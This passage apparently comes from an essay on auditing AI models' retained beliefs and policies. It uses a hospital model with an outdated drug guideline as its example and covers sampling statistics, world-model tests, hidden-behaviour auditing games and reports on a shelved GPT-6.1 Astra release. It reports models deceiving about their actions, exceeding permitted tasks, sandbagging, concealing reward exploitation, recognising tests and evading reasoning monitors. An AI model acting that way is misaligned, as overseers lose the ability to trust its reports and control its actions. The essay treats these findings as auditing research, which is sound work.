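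### A procedure for the belief about drug A

The company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a trigger and a scope. The withdrawal notice is a trigger, and so is a fixed date for claims that change quickly. The scope should include the treatment of C and anything that relied on the guideline, such as how much of A the pharmacy stocks. It should also include the system's notes and databases, because doctors consult the whole system.
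2. Sample claims. The auditor draws claims at random, separately for groups that change at different rates. She also tests the claims that could do the most harm, but reports them separately because hand-picked claims don't give an error rate.
3. Elicit each claim in several wordings and in use. She asks for the first treatment for C, rewords the question, and then asks the model to draft a prescription and a monthly drug order.
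4. Compare the answers with current sources that are independent of the training data. A textbook that repeats the old guideline doesn't count.
5. Trace the grounds where possible, using logs, source tags or a search of the training text.
6. Decide whether to keep, qualify or revise each claim. The company keeps a claim that has current, independent support. It qualifies one whose support covers only some patients or is unsettled, and revises one that the evidence contradicts.
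7. Retest related claims, together with some unrelated ones that the correction should have left alone.

Researchers already elicit claims, compare them with current guidelines, trace their sources and retest related facts, though mostly in separate studies. The full sequence, the triggers and the rule for deciding what to do with a claim are proposals, not established practice.

The comparison comes before the tracing because a good current source can settle whether to rely on a claim, while tracing often fails, as it did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

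To elicit a model's beliefs, an auditor can use the tests of belief depth from *Believe It or Not*. She should also count refusals, because the paper's scores leave them out. When asked about events after the training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the retrained model about 20% of the time. Leaving out refusals suits a study of implanted beliefs, but a hospital also needs to know how often its model gives no answer.

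If the society has withdrawn the guideline without explanation and no good trial exists, the auditor should probably qualify the claim about A. The system could report that the society once recommended A and that no current recommendation has replaced it. The company might put this correction in a database that the system searches before answering, because editing its parameters often leaves related answers unchanged. The retest would show whether the system uses the database when it drafts a drug order.

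### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose the auditor asks 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A model with an error rate of 1% would answer all 300 questions correctly with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. If the auditor finds no errors, she can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n questions with no errors, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. If she finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

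The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that she recognises every error. If her 300 questions are ten wordings each of 30 claims, and the model tends to get the wordings of a claim all right or all wrong, she has tested only about 30 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If the 300 questions are independent but her checks catch only 80% of errors, the limit rises to 1.25%.

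The result also applies only to the kind of questions she sampled. In the earlier example, the hospital asks 10,000 questions a month, of which 40 are about the first treatment for C. A model that is wrong about all 40 and right about everything else has an error rate of 0.4%, well below the 1% limit. The chance that 300 random questions include none of the 40 is 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 30%. So a sample can contain no errors even if the model is wrong every time it is asked about the first treatment for C.

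Sampling each group of claims separately avoids this problem but requires more questions. With ten groups, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach about 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten 1% limits at once, the auditor needs about 528 clean answers from each group.

### Testing whether a model has a coherent map

Nobody can test a model on every combination of symptoms, drugs and test results. How well it handles the untested combinations depends partly on its world model, its internal representation of its surroundings and how they change. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For a taxi, for example, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and each turn leads to a new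 intersection.

Researchers had often tested such models by checking whether their next step was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can mislead, using a variant of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

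They propose two tests that compare longer continuations:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other.

In the compression test, the model scores 1 for a pair of sequences if it treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't. The distinction test measures recall, the share of the states' real differences that the model captures, and precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

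Vafa and colleagues trained three models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks. They trained a probe to predict the taxi's current intersection from each model's internal state.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
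|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, yet it treated only about a tenth of equivalent pairs alike. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at that model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the incoherence.

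The faulty maps mattered when the models were forced off their chosen routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes about half the time when 75% of turns were replaced. More varied training data seems to have given it a better map, though it was the worst prepared for finding short routes.

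They also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible arrangement, but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. A model can therefore get a perfect score on a task even when its world model of that task is incoherent. GPT-4 is an old model, so these scores don't show how well current systems would do.

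An auditor could adapt both tests to medicine. She could write the same patient's history in two orders and check whether the model gives the same advice at every later stage. She could then change only the patient's kidney function and check whether some later advice differs. Clinicians would have to judge which histories are equivalent, since medicine has no complete list of states and rules. Vafa and colleagues leave domains without such a list to future work.

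A model's map of a city can also be perfectly coherent but out of date because some streets have since closed. So the auditor must score the model against the current city, or in the medical case, against current treatment advice.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Vafa and colleagues need to know the true structure to score a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start instead from an agent that is good at reaching goals. They prove that, under certain conditions, an auditor can recover the probabilities that govern the agent's surroundings just by giving the agent goals and observing its choices.

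By a world model, they mean an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, this could be the probability that a patient with C who receives drug A has recovered by the next visit. The method works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a state, an action and an outcome whose probability she wants to know.
2. She gives the agent a choice between two goals. It can press a left-hand button and then try to get the outcome at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right-hand button and try to get it more than k times.
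3. A competent agent presses the button for the goal that is more likely to succeed.
4. She repeats this with different values of k until she finds where the agent switches.

If the true probability is 0.8, an ideal agent presses the right-hand button for every k up to 79 and the left-hand one from 80 upwards. The auditor can estimate the probability as 0.8 from the switch at 80 out of 100, without looking inside the agent or asking what it believes.

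Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The error in the estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. The error is at most about 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with up to 11 sub-goals, and at most about 0.06 if it can handle up to 101. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit at 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard even if its world model contains almost no information about a rare side effect.

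The proof relies on strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states, at least two actions and a way to get from every state to every other. The probabilities of moving between states must stay constant, and the agent must see the whole state and choose without randomness. Medicine doesn't meet several of these conditions. Some harms are permanent, so a patient can't return to every earlier state, and doctors rarely know everything relevant about a patient.

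Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The extended result covers agents that choose at random and surroundings that they see only in part. For a randomising agent that sees the whole state, δ must be below 1/2, and the agent must handle goals with up to 2n + 1 sub-goals. The error is then at most

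√[2P(1 − P)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this comes to about 0.07. The precision is close to the original result's, but the agent has to handle goals about twice as long. An agent can't avoid encoding its surroundings just by acting randomly some of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, but the world was tiny and satisfied the theorem's other assumptions.

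Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not encode any of the probabilities if it considers only the immediate result of its next action, so its choices can't reveal them. A medical model that only names a first treatment may be closer to this case than to an agent that manages a patient's care over many visits.

Assuming competence is a further problem in a re-audit, because the auditor wants to find out whether an old policy still works. If the world has changed, she can't assume a low failure rate. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent need only be nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same method then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. The auditor could compare the recovered probabilities with recent trials to find where the model is out of date.

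This variant seems the most useful for retained beliefs, but it requires the agent to act consistently on its own picture of the world. Language models that recognise new medical evidence without fully applying it may not meet this requirement. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the encoded model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, an auditor would still have to show that the system's answers depend on the recovered information before calling it a belief.

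### Searching for a hidden policy

The auditor can test for goal misgeneralisation if she already suspects which wrong goal a system has learned. In an auditing game, she starts without that suspicion. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to discover what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a later game in which auditors who could only send prompts and read answers could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

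People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praised the work of researchers at the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

For each of 14 behaviours, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. This gave 56 models (14 behaviours × 2 types of training data × 2 methods).

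The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and sometimes had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
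| Chat, plus samples of what the model thinks a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal state meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same tools worked no better than ordinary chat. It often failed to use the tools, and it never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

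The attempt to make models honest worked less well than using no tool. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those false leads. A company should therefore investigate a model's confession before treating it as a finding.

The investigator's success depended as much on how the model had learned its behaviour as on the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Models trained on descriptions of their behaviour confessed more readily than those trained only on examples of it.

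A model may be able to report a policy it has read about more easily than one it acquired through practice, which fits the earlier distinction between knowing that and knowing how. The medical model acquired its policy of recommending A partly from clinicians' ratings, so asking the model about the policy may reveal less than watching what it recommends.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence when the hidden policy would have been hard to find. Suppose the auditor has a credence of 0.1 that the model has a hidden policy of favouring one manufacturer's drugs. Suppose also that she would never wrongly accuse a sound model. If she would find such a policy 22.2% of the time, then after finding nothing her credence should fall only to

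(0.1 × 0.778) / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

The most successful combination of tool and training method in the benchmark succeeded 86.6% of the time. At that rate, her credence would fall to about 0.015.

The assumption about false accusations is generous. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. However, a more capable investigator might use the same tools better.

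### A policy that OpenAI rejected after testing

AI companies already test policies before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether its model respects warnings, whether it deceives users when a search tool is broken and whether it behaves differently in tests. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also evaluated the model.

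In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model, including inaccurate accounts of its actions. The model also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

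The model had improved in another way, becoming less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. A policy of persisting can help a model finish tasks but make it less likely to stop at the limits of what a user has authorised. OpenAI judged the policy against both aims, much as a hospital might reject a model that chooses drugs well but changes prescriptions without asking.

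The case shows that a company can reject a trained policy because of an audit. But neither Rai nor Mint reports how often the model failed or what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set the right threshold.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which would revise its policy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

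In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6 Astra is the model OpenAI released in September, so the comparison doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than the version OpenAI rejected.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra also illustrate how much a clean score depends on the test. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI designed an evaluation that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases.

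The UK institute found the opposite order in its simulations, where GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Both results can be correct because the two organisations tested different situations. Even within OpenAI's test, a measured rate of 0% would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% if there were 300 independent runs, or up to about 6% if there were 50.

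### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave better because it recognises that someone is testing it. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, who expects future versions to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. An audit can be misleading even if the model recognises only some of the tests.

Suppose a model oversteps its permission in 5% of real tasks. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of tests and never oversteps when it does. Its error rate in the audit will be

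0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The chance of a clean result in 300 tests is then 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. After such a result, the auditor might report a limit of 1% for a model whose real rate is 5%. To allow for recognition, she would have to divide her limit by the share of tests that the model fails to recognise. If that share is 10%, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. She will rarely know the share, because a model can recognise a test without revealing this in what it writes.

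She can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real work. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating how OpenAI's staff use its coding tool. A hospital could go further and have a pharmacist review a random sample of the model's real recommendations before anyone acts on them. The conversations that produced those recommendations would contain nothing to mark them as a test, and they come from the distribution the hospital cares about.

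Reading a model's written reasoning offers some protection, but that protection may be weakening. OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

Test recognition is a bigger problem for policies than for outdated beliefs. If the medical model has never learned that the society withdrew the guideline, recognising a test won't help it give the current answer. But a model that has learned both the new guideline and a habit of recommending A could follow the guideline in tests and the habit elsewhere. One planted behaviour in AuditBench similarly depended on the user. The model gave only positive feedback to people it took to be from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, but when the investigator could sample the model's predictions of what users would write, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with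 the weaker training against confessing.

### Using a system's beliefs to check its beliefs

A company might save money by having the medical model audit itself. But if the model checks its belief about A against its own answer on whether the guideline is still in force, that answer comes from the same training that produced the belief. The belief and the answer will probably agree even if the guideline is no longer in force.

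A second AI model may share the first one's errors. Suppose the medical model is wrong about 10% of the claims in an audit, and the model checking it makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases. If the checker makes no other mistakes, it will report an error rate of 4%. If it finds no errors in a sample of 300 claims, the upper limit on the true error rate would be about 2.5% instead of 1%. Both *Believe It or Not* and AuditBench used language models to judge answers. Those judges were told which false belief or hidden behaviour to look for, which made their task easier than judging an open question about medicine.

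Researchers who look inside a model can also assume what they set out to show. They sometimes change the model's representation of the world and take a matching change in its behaviour as evidence that it has a world model. Richens and colleagues warn that this may be circular, because anyone who expects the agent to adapt well to such changes is already assuming that it has a causal model of the world.

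Some dependence on existing beliefs is unavoidable, as conservatives point out. A pharmacist who checks the society's website relies on her ability to read and her belief that the site is genuine. But she can test her reading separately, and she can telephone the society if she doubts the website. Her check is useful because it could show that her belief about A is wrong even if she was confident of it.

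The same standard allows a limited form of self-audit. A company could first test whether the medical model correctly reads notices whose meaning pharmacists agree on. It could then have the model compare its advice with the society's current website and mark any conflicts. The model would still rely on abilities from its training, but it would not use its old belief about A to decide whether A is the right treatment. A pharmacist should also check a random sample of the cases where the model finds no conflict, because the model may have misread a notice to fit what it already believed.
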